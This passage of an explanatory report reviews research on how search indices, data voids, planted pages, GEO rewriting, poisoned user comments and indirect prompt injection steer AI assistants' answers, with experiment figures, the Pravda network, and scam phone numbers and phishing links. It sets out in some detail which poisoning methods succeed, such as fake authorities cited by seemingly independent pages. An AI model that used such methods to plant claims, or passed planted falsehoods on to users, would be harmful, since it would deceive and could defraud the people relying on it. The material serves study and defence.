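Courts and governments can also require a search engine to hide pages. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, people in Europe have been able to ask search engines to stop showing certain pages in searches for their names. The page stays in the index and can still appear for other queries. If an assistant answers a question about a named surgeon by searching for a malpractice case at a particular hospital, it might find a page that a search for the surgeon's name would omit. Google mostly limits these removals to searches made from Europe, so the result could also depend on the location the assistant sends with its query.

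Censorship in China is much broader. *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found more than 60,000 rules that restricted search results on eight platforms in China, including Baidu and Microsoft's Bing. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader and affected more results. Some rules blocked all results, while others allowed results only from approved sources. When a search returns nothing, a model can at least tell the user so. Results from only approved sources look like those of a successful search, so the model may report the position those sources share as settled fact.

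Censorship in an assistant's answer is hard to trace to a search index, because a developer can produce the same answer by training the model or filtering its output. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, on political questions in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search had the relevant information, so the index had not caused those refusals. To measure an index's contribution, researchers would have to give the same model censored and uncensored results for the same question.

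### Experiments on rankings and voters

Concern about the power of search rankings predates AI assistants. *The search engine manipulation effect* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about the candidates, stated a preference and then researched the election on a mock search engine. The researchers randomly assigned them to rankings that favoured one candidate, favoured the other or mixed the two. They concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, and that many participants didn't notice the bias.

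That percentage is a relative increase. If a candidate's support rises from 50 people in 100 to 60, the shift is 20%, although only ten people in 100 have changed their minds. The American participants were also judging an Australian election that most knew little about. The effect was smaller among Indian voters during their country's 2014 election.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and found a shift of 39.0%. A warning about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. But *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) found no effect of order when people with mild opinions on debated topics saw a balanced set of results. Its exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they examined. If so, biased rankings persuade people mainly by determining which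 pages they open.

People often stop after the first few search results, but a model can read ten extracts at once, so moving a page from second place to eighth may matter less to a model, as long as the developer gives it at least eight results. Chen and colleagues found that the order of search results affected how GPT-4o ranked businesses, while the voter experiments measured people's preferences after they had browsed for themselves. An assistant's user usually reads one answer and never sees the search ranking, so neither kind of experiment shows how far a biased index could shift that user's vote.

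### Abuse and accidents

Regulators have documented at least one case of an index owner abusing its rankings. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping comparison service and demoting rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. A model that retrieves only the first ten results would miss a rival ranked there, though shoppers could still find it by clicking through.

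The case concerned search results shown to people. An index owner could also secretly demote accurate pages to change what assistants assert, for example to protect a politician or a business partner, but this danger is still hypothetical. Outsiders would struggle to prove it, because the owner could attribute the demotion to a spam filter.

A search supplier's mistakes can also look like abuse. On June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Bing's image search returned no results for "tank man", the nickname of the protester who stood in front of a column of tanks, even for users outside China. Microsoft blamed human error. Reuters reported similar problems at smaller search engines that licensed Microsoft's results, such as DuckDuckGo.

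When Bing's API went down on May 23, 2024, Copilot, DuckDuckGo and ChatGPT's web search all failed, TechCrunch reported. Users knew that something was wrong. If Bing's results had only been missing a recall notice, all three services would have appeared to be working.

### When four assistants fail together

Suppose four assistants each have a 2% chance of giving a wrong answer about the heater, and every error comes from the index. If they share one index, there is a 2% chance that all four are wrong; otherwise, all four are correct. If they use four indices that fail independently, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.02⁴, or 0.000016%, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

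| | One shared index | Four independent indices |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of wrong answers | 2% | 2% |
| Chance that all four are wrong | 2% | 0.000016% |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 2% | 7.8% |

Separate indices let a user find an error by asking a second assistant. The second assistant always repeats the mistake if both share an index, but does so only 2% of the time if their indices are independent. Separate indices don't make the average answer more accurate, and they make it more likely that at least one assistant is wrong.

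Real assistants fall between these cases. Suppose a shared index causes half of each assistant's errors, and the other half arise independently. The chance that all four are wrong is then about 1%, half the figure for a single index but more than 60,000 times the figure for four independent ones. Four indices could also share an error if they all copied it from the same publisher.

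## Planting pages where little reliable material exists

Outsiders can sometimes change an assistant's answer by adding a page, as an index owner can by removing one. Search poisoning means publishing or altering web content so that searches return false or harmful material. It is easiest in a data void, a search term or question with little or no reliable material online.

Suppose a rival company publishes a page about "coildrift", an invented fault in the fictional Calder 40 heater, and no other page contains the word. In an index of a billion pages, the word's keyword weight would be 9, the highest possible, compared with 6 for "Calder". If the index includes the rival's page, a search for "Calder 40 coildrift" will probably rank it first, even if it is on an obscure site. Embedding-based matching doesn't solve the problem, because it returns the passages nearest to the query even when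 none is close.

A false page can reach a model more easily in a data void than on a well-covered subject, because it doesn't have to compete with accurate pages. The model then has no accurate pages to compare it with, and it probably learned nothing about the subject in training. Someone looking at a list of search results might notice that all the sites were unfamiliar, but an assistant's user may miss this because they see a finished answer.

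In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the researcher danah boyd recalls that designers built search engines to return something, so the engines never indicated when there was too little information on a subject. Xie and colleagues showed that a model is more likely to decline to answer a question if it finds pages indicating that there is no answer, but people don't publish pages denying a fault they have never heard of.

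### Five types of data void

Michael Golebiewski, a manager at Microsoft's Bing, coined the term "data void". *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gave the original account and used Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people, to show how little it could take to fill one. In February 2018, almost nobody searched Bing for the community, and most of the results were pages that websites generate automatically for every US town. Someone could therefore have put a new site on the first page of results fairly easily. Fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to look at the second page.

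In an expanded version of the report, Golebiewski and boyd (2019) describe five types of data void:

| Type | How the void arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People search for a name or place before reliable reports exist | Sutherland Springs, Texas, after a 2017 church shooting that online posts falsely blamed on antifa |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, publish pages that use it, then spread it | "Crisis actors", a phrase that conspiracy theorists promoted after mass shootings |
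| Outdated terms | Publishers stop using a term before people stop searching for it | "Social justice", as its opponents came to produce more of the new content |
| Fragmented concepts | Different wordings for one subject lead to separate groups of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" |
| Problematic queries | Few reliable pages address a loaded or disturbing question directly | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

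Voids around breaking news close once journalists publish reliable reports, but others can last for years. An index owner can remove a harmful page, but another can take its place, so removal is a weak defence unless somebody also publishes accurate pages.

### Fifty-six planted pages

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how AI assistants respond when a single page fills a data void. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, they invented 56 harmless false claims covering all five types and published one page about each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and another defined the made-up term "algorithmic sanctuary zones".

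Twenty-five days later, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 answers. The questions contained the planted term or claim because the researchers assumed that someone had already encouraged the user to look it up.

Planted content appeared in 156 answers (31.0%). The assistants cited the page in 144 of them, used its content without a citation in five, and only listed the link in seven. Before publishing the pages, the researchers had asked ChatGPT about 23 of the claims. It denied 17 and related the other six to existing ideas.

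The table compares the effects of the page's visibility, the user's tone and the choice of assistant. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3. Each odds ratio compares one condition with the average for its group, after adjusting for the other factors. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Condition | Answers with planted content | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
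|---|---|---|---|
| High visibility | 56% | 17.5 | 12–25 |
| Medium visibility | 29% | 3.4 | 2.4–5.0 |
| Low visibility | 0% | 0.02 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Excited tone | 34% | 1.3 | 0.9–1.8 |
| Neutral tone | 31% | 1.0 | 0.6–1.6 |
| Sceptical tone | 28% | 0.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Gemini | 33% | 1.2 | 0.9–1.7 |
| ChatGPT | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6–1.4 |
| Sonar Pro | 30% | 0.9 | 0.7–1.2 |

Visibility had by far the largest effect. The high-visibility pages were on an established website, and the medium-visibility pages were on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google. The low-visibility pages were on new sites that search engines had to find without a submission, and none of these pages appeared in an answer. Excluding these pages raises the success rate to 42.3%. Both rates depend on how many pages the researchers assigned to each level, so neither is an estimate of how often real attempts succeed.

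The confidence intervals for visibility are probably too narrow, because each claim had only one level of visibility and the researchers used a statistical approximation that tends to understate uncertainty. But even with wider intervals, a gap between 0% and 56% would be too large to attribute to chance.

Neither tone nor the choice of assistant had a statistically significant effect on whether answers included planted content. Further tests ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds relative to the group average, though smaller effects remain possible. The assistants did differ when high-visibility and medium-visibility pages were counted separately. Gemini included planted content in 78% of answers about high-visibility pages and 14% of those about medium-visibility ones, while ChatGPT's rates were 38% and 43%. Google had indexed both sets of pages within two days, so Gemini's lower rate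 for the medium-visibility pages can't be explained by their absence from the index. Google's ranking may favour established sites more than the rankings of ChatGPT's suppliers do, but the gap could also arise because the two sets of pages made different claims.

Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, only 40 (26.8%) included a warning or another sign of doubt. The share was 41% for sceptical questions, 25% for excited ones and 16% for neutral ones, so a sceptical tone did more to produce warnings than to keep planted content out. The other 109 answers, 22% of all 504, passed on planted content without either. This is the experiment's closest measure of a change in what the assistants asserted.

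Claims tied to recent events had the highest odds of success, at 3.6 times the average. Loaded questions, such as why governments were using 5G towers to push people into rural areas, had the lowest, at 0.29 times the average. Writing the pages with techniques from generative engine optimization (GEO), which aims to get content into AI answers, made no detectable difference. When the researchers added more phrases from the planted pages to the neutral questions, the success rate rose from 31% to 39%, so a campaign may gain by teaching people which words to search for.

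### Posting on sites that assistants already cite

An outsider can also post on sites that assistants already cite. The Fudan University study by Liu and colleagues, which found that some assistants rely heavily on just 20 sites, analyzed 17,211 citations from ten assistants. Six to ten of each assistant's ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish.

The researchers tried to open accounts and publish test posts on 22 platforms behind frequently cited sites. Fifteen had low or medium barriers to both steps, and 18 approved posts within minutes or showed no sign of reviewing them. A few required an identity check, a large following or past activity. These results describe the platforms rather than the pages that assistants cited. YouTube, for example, hosts official channels as well as videos from anyone with an account.

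In April 2026, the researchers published 27 articles, covering three subjects on each of nine platforms. The articles contained invented names and figures that the researchers could trace in later answers. They then questioned the ten assistants for seven days.

| Subject | Assistants that cited an article | Later answers with a citation | Later answers with an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
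| An invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| An invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The last two columns include only answers from the day an assistant first cited one of the articles onward, so they leave out assistants that never cited one. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated an invented detail. Perplexity cited the articles on the engineering concept in 37% of its later answers but never repeated any of their invented details.

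The keyboard was as new to the web as the engineering concept, yet fewer assistants cited it. Questions about which keyboard to buy may also have brought up pages about real keyboards. Even when a name is invented, reliable material can already exist for some questions about the kind of thing it describes.

The researchers repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a toy, a bookstore and a television show, and published three posts about each. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one answer within a week (95% confidence interval: 60% to 98%). This threshold was easy to meet because each invention had 210 answers in which to appear. Of all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail.

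Eight assistants cited the most successful invention, a photography project, while none cited a scented storage box. The researchers think the assistants misread the box's name or rewrote it. DeepSeek cited none of the ten inventions.

The choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched pairs of articles about remote travel destinations, the article on the frequently cited platform always appeared in an answer before the other. On rarely cited platforms, it took at least 20 posts before any assistant used one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog had no effect within a week. Publishing 20 articles instead of one on the same frequently cited platform raised the number of citations about fivefold, though the single article and the set of 20 were about different invented subjects.

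The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but four days later Doubao was still citing the ones on the engineering concept, perhaps from stored copies.

The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the company had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously published unrelated commercial posts. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details, which had not appeared in any answer before the purchase. A single purchase shows that such a service can work, but not how often.

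### The Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence AI answers in this way is the Pravda network, a group of websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). It mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people read it. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

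The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to target chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and reported that they repeated the stories in 33% of answers.

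Critics call the network's apparent tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they enter a model's training data or search results. The developers of the language model TildeOpen excluded the network from their training data for this reason.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that data voids explain the results better. They object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions or its scoring method, used obscure questions, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

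In their own test, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok several times from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were among the 320 answers to narrow questions, which were either NewsGuard's or ones the researchers had matched to obscure Pravda stories. None of the other 96 answers, which were about widely debunked claims, cited Pravda. If mass publication had overwhelmed reliable sources in general, some of those 96 should have cited it.

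Data voids explain the Pravda citations better than they explain the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Most of the false answers must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as other websites, the models' training or fabrication by the models. Copilot could have cited Pravda most because of Bing's index or because of how Copilot chooses sources, and the test doesn't show which.

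The two explanations are also compatible. Alyukov and colleagues reason that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But among millions of articles, some will contain details no reliable outlet has covered, and Guerra and colleagues showed that one page can be enough. Mass publication could therefore work by filling many voids, even if it doesn't outrank reliable reporting on any major subject.

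Lawfare makes a similar argument about false stories that spread across many fringe sites until AI systems pick them up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids.

Later tests have produced very different rates, probably in large part because their questions differed. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of its 128 relevant answers.

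The think tank Demos tested five AI models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, used an automated system to question chatbots on a larger scale. They found that leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier studies had suggested. The chatbots did so less on general questions about Ukraine than on questions about the Kremlin's own narratives, which fits the data-void explanation. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

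The amount of reliable material available may also depend on the language of the question. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Citing such a source doesn't mean that the answer repeated a false claim. The rates did not rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame the way the assistants retrieve pages rather than a campaign timed for the vote. There may also be fewer independent pages about Latvian politics in Russian.

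Israel, like Russia, has been linked to mass publication of this kind. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published about a hundred reports in nine days. An advertising firm created the site with Israeli government money, according to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a US think tank. It is unknown whether the reports changed any chatbot's answers.

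### When reliable coverage exists

None of these tests can show how much harder it is to plant a false claim about a well-covered subject. Guerra and colleagues found that success varied greatly from one void to another, so comparing a void with a different, well-covered subject wouldn't isolate the effect of the void. A fair test would keep the subject as similar as possible, but planting false claims about something like vaccines could do harm.

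A few results suggest that existing coverage offers some protection against planted pages. The debate over junior programmers was already widely covered, and only 4% of later answers repeated the researchers' invented details. Guerra and colleagues tied one claim to the heavily reported Epstein case, and planted content appeared in one of nine answers. But the type of question or the visibility of the page also differed from the cases where planting worked better.

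A well-covered subject can also contain voids. Journalists reported widely on the Singapore Airshow, but none had reason to explain why its small aircraft were red. Similarly, the regulator's recall notice for the Calder 40 could be in every index and still not mention coildrift.

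## Competing with reliable sources on established subjects

A page about an invented fault may have no competitors. A page claiming that space heaters are safe to leave on overnight competes with fire services and regulators that say the opposite. To change an assistant's answer, the search has to return the page alongside those sources, and the model has to accept its claim despite them. If *E* is the search returning the planted page and *M* is the answer repeating its message, then:

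P(*M*) = P(*E*) × P(*M* | *E*)

The chance that a planted message appears in a model's answer is the chance that a search returns the planted page, multiplied by the chance that the model repeats the message after seeing the page. This assumes that the message can't reach the answer any other way. Many experiments measure only the second factor, because the researchers give the planted page to the model. If a model repeats the message half the time it sees the page, but searches return the page only one time in ten, the overall rate is 5%.

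### Four ways to influence an answer

| Practice | What its author tries to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine optimization (SEO) | A page's position in search results | A heater shop writes clearer page titles and gets other sites to link to it |
| GEO | How likely a model is to use or cite a page | The shop adds statistics and quotations to its safety advice |
| Search poisoning | What the web appears to establish | A seller publishes false claims that fire services approve of overnight use |
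| Hidden instructions | What the model does after reading a page | Text that human readers can't see tells the model to recommend the shop |

Security researchers call the last practice indirect prompt injection, and Google's security team has searched the public web for examples. The other three practices give the model evidence rather than instructions.

One page can combine several of these practices, and the line between optimization and manipulation is unclear. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) reports that models favour text that closely matches the user's query. A shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may therefore win a recommendation even if the claim is false. Matching likely queries is normal SEO, so a filter can't detect manipulation from the wording alone and would have to check whether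 the claim is true.

Older tricks for fooling search engines, such as stuffing a page with keywords, seem to work poorly on AI search. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, reports a Fudan University study in which AI search systems filtered out 99.78% of these older tricks. Techniques designed for AI search doubled the chance that manipulated text would reach an answer.

### Does GEO work?

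Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* (2024). For each of about 1,000 queries, they took five web pages, rewrote one and left the other four unchanged. The rewrites included adding statistics, quotations or a more authoritative tone. Some substantially increased the page's visibility, which the researchers measured mainly by the share of the answer's words devoted to it.

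*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar techniques on more than 1,900 queries about products, news, debates and general questions, measuring how many places a page rose in the model's citation order. Only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject area produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, all of them for products, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics pushed pages down by 0.8 places on debate questions.

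A page's position in the model's input mattered far more than rewriting. Moving an unchanged page to the top of the input raised it by 0.7 to 2.8 places, depending on the subject, while the best rewriting technique raised a page by 0.36 places. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier.

Puerto and colleagues also let competitors use the same technique, and the average gain shrank steadily as more of them did. Citation order is zero-sum, so if ten heater sellers all rewrite their pages, their average position is still 5.5.

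Text tuned to a particular model can do much better than text that follows general writing advice. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2026) describes CORE, a method that repeatedly revises a product's text according to how a model ranks it. Models normally kept close to the order of Amazon's search results, but after CORE revised the text of a product that the search had placed last of ten, they ranked it first in 80.3% of trials.

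For a test on live web pages, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published six versions of a product for each of 80 fictional brands. The versions had the same specifications but different descriptions and reviews, and five of them came from GEO methods. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The table shows how often the CORE version did when all six had the same price:

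| Assistant | Links in random order | CORE version listed last | CORE version listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-6 | 82.5% | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Grok | 65.0% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Thinking | 82.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |

CORE beat the 17% baseline every time, but Gemini's figures are hard to explain, because its preference for CORE nearly disappeared whether the link was first or last. The link's position therefore can't be the reason. With slightly different prices, two assistants chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands. The researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to tune some of CORE's text, which gave CORE an advantage with ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of through web pages, ranked the CORE version last on average.

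GEO can also turn into poisoning. One of the five methods is to have a model add compelling statistics, which can be hypothetical. All 80 descriptions produced this way contained numbers that the product specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention".

Kong and colleagues gave the assistants the pages' addresses, so their test doesn't show whether a search would have found the pages. In a survey of the field, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) concludes that relevance to the query and position are the two most robust factors, and that general writing techniques carry over poorly between settings. A seller will probably gain little from generic GEO advice but may gain a lot by tuning text against a specific model, provided the search returns the page.

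### Comments on pages that agents already read

An attacker can add text to a page that already appears in search results instead of trying to get a new page into them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Deep-research agents run many searches for one question and write a report with citations. The researchers asked three open-source agents that used Google results and GPT-4o mini 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants.

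Sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. The same pages often came up for differently worded questions, so an attacker wouldn't need to predict a user's exact words. The researchers intercepted the search results rather than posting anything online. Whenever a chosen page appeared, they added about 13 words to its snippet to promote something invented, such as a restaurant.

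| Outcome with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returned the page | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| The report named the invented item, if the search returned the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| The report named the invented item, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The study's summary gives the range from the middle row, 38% to 51%, but the bottom row better reflects the attack's overall success. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads and the researchers altered three pages per topic. The planted text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, yet the invented item appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

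Reliable sources seemed to help mainly by keeping user comments out of the results. For questions about weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the chosen page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate that subject. The researchers then tried 460 questions adapted from online supplement communities, mostly about compounds with little good evidence. The altered text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

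The results also depended on what was invented. When the search returned the altered page, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in only 30%.

These results don't show that a comment can overturn an established fact, because adding a restaurant to a list of good ones doesn't contradict any source. A claim that heaters are safe overnight would contradict the fire service. The experiment also used an old, small model. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without putting false material online, but they counted the agents' citations. User-generated content accounted for 12.1% of citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent, so the two products may differ greatly in their exposure to such comments.

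### Endorsement across 13 models

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured whether models would recommend an attacker's product when planted pages appeared among real search results. They used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each attack replaced one or three of Google's ten results with planted pages, so the experiment assumes that the attacker has already gotten pages into the results.

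Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%, and the average for all 13 models was 13.4%. Cheaper models recommended it more often than more expensive models from the same company. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 12.5% of cases, and DeepSeek's Flash model did so in 20.1%, compared with 9.1% for its Pro model.

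| Planted material | Average success rate | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A misleading snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that imitates an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem independent | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A false authority and two pages that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

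Developers have trained models to resist instructions in web pages, which may be why hidden instructions almost always failed. Apparent evidence worked much better. In 15% of the failed attacks in the last row, the answer still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim.

The success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Flash rose with the number of distinct sources, from 39% with one planted page to 55% with two and 77% with three that seemed independent. Repeating the same page made little difference.

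Mistaking pages from one source for independent evidence can make a weak claim look probable. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 10 that an unfamiliar heater is the best choice, and each independent favourable page triples those odds. Three such pages raise them to 27 to 10, a probability of 73%. If one seller wrote all three, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds should rise only to 3 to 10, or 23%.

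Moving the three planted pages between the top, middle and bottom of the results had no significant effect. This seems to contradict *C-SEO Bench*, where position mattered more than wording, but the two studies measured different outcomes. *C-SEO Bench* measured which source a model cited first, while Chen and colleagues measured whether a model recommended a product after receiving all ten results. A page's rank may still determine whether the model receives the page, even if it matters little after that.

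The choice of model mattered much more here than in Guerra and colleagues' data-void experiment, where ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro included planted content at similar rates. One likely reason is that models weigh conflicting sources differently, and a data void contains few of them. Success in the data-void experiment also depended on whether a search found the planted page, whereas Chen and colleagues guaranteed that it would, so the model was the main source of variation. The two experiments also measured different outcomes, inclusion and endorsement, and an answer can include planted content while warning against it. Three products may also span a narrower range than 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model clearly tested in both experiments, and it was the most vulnerable model in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

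The models that resisted seem to have done so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini searched little and apparently relied on what it had learned in training. Relying on training may protect it on familiar subjects but not on new ones. In another test, the researchers planted pages about invented add-ons for AI agents. GPT-5.4 mini recommended installing them in 17 of 18 cases, while Claude never did.

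### False phone numbers and phishing links

Criminals can profit without changing anyone's view of a well-known fact. An airline's real support number is easy to find, but a customer who gets a false one from an assistant may give their card details to a scammer.

In December 2025 Aurascape, an AI security company, described a campaign to spread false airline support numbers. Attackers had placed the numbers on hacked government and university websites, popular blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Gizmodo, reporting on Aurascape's investigation, named Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews as products that could give out scam numbers. Aurascape, which sells protection against such threats, presented evidence that false numbers reached AI answers but did not count the people who lost money.

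At least one person appears to have lost card details this way. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* describes a customer named Rivlin, who called a false support line and gave a card number to someone who knew the pickup location and quoted accurate prices. Rivlin found fraudulent charges the next morning. The marketing firm Return On Now (2026) describes what seems to be the same case, in which an AI Overview supplied a false number for a shuttle connected with the Royal Caribbean cruise line. Aurascape's campaign concerned airlines, so Rivlin's loss doesn't confirm that anyone was defrauded through those numbers.

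Later reports add less evidence than one might expect from how many there are. The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation in which callers, possibly including Rivlin, reached impostors. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) relays the view that the phone numbers probably come from obscure websites, which is plausible but remains an inference.

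In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked a model for the login page of Wells Fargo, a US bank, and got a phishing site, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025). But models had invented most of the wrong addresses in Netcraft's research that year, and these led to unregistered or inactive sites that a criminal could have claimed later.

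By June 2026 the problem had changed. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that four AI products linked to live sites under attackers' control in a test of nearly 3,000 questions about companies' web pages. According to SecurityLab, malicious links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers and made up 0.28% of 20,706 links. One answer described a fake shop as the official site of Kohl's, a US department store. Copilot's first link in response to a question about Wells Fargo led to an imitation of the bank's login page.

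Netcraft's own staff asked these questions, so the test demonstrates a danger but doesn't show that anyone lost money. The attackers may not have designed their pages for AI search, since a phishing site built to fool people can also end up in an index. TechRadar reports that Microsoft has found attackers leading chatbots to recommend malicious download sites.

### Filtering sources and checking claims

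Blocking every site that lets the public post would keep out poisoned comments on those sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight such sites, Co-STORM's average quality score barely fell, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But the agent didn't search for replacements, so it used about two fewer pages per question, and the score may not reflect the loss of first-hand advice. A list of trusted sites would instead have let through false phone numbers on hacked government pages.

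Filtering out unnatural text doesn't solve the problem either. The planted sentences in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter would have discarded genuine comments and kept the false ones. Comparing finished reports didn't help, because a poisoned report differed little from a clean answer to the same question.

When malicious links are rare, even an accurate filter can reject more legitimate links than malicious ones. Suppose a filter catches 95% of malicious links and wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate ones. In Netcraft's sample, about 58 of the 20,706 links were malicious. The filter would catch 55 of them and reject 413 legitimate links, so 88% of its rejections would be mistakes.

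Instructions to be careful can have a similar drawback. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested defences against pages rewritten to win citations with their facts unchanged. Telling GPT-5.5 to scrutinise its sources reduced its use of the rewritten pages from 45.5% to 36.4% of answers. But its use of ordinary pages also fell, from 89.7% to 71.7%, compared with answers to the same questions without the rewritten pages.

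Their own defence, GEO Defender, did much better. It trains a reranker to demote rewritten pages, then gives the model guidance based on earlier successes and failures. Across five models, the share of answers that used a rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the use of ordinary pages rose from 87.8% to 94.1%. But the reranker chose five pages from ten, so an ordinary page would have an even chance of being chosen, and the rewriting didn't cause all of the original 50.3%. The rewritten pages were also still accurate, so the same defence might demote a fire service's pages if it had hired a GEO consultant.

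A model that resists false claims can also reject true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main endorsement test, but in eight of ten cases with no planted pages, it denied that OpenClaw, a real AI agent, or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini never made this mistake. When Chen and colleagues told three models that were more vulnerable to attack to check sources against one another, the attacks succeeded less often, but for Gemini 3 Flash the success rate fell only from 31.4% to 24.6%.

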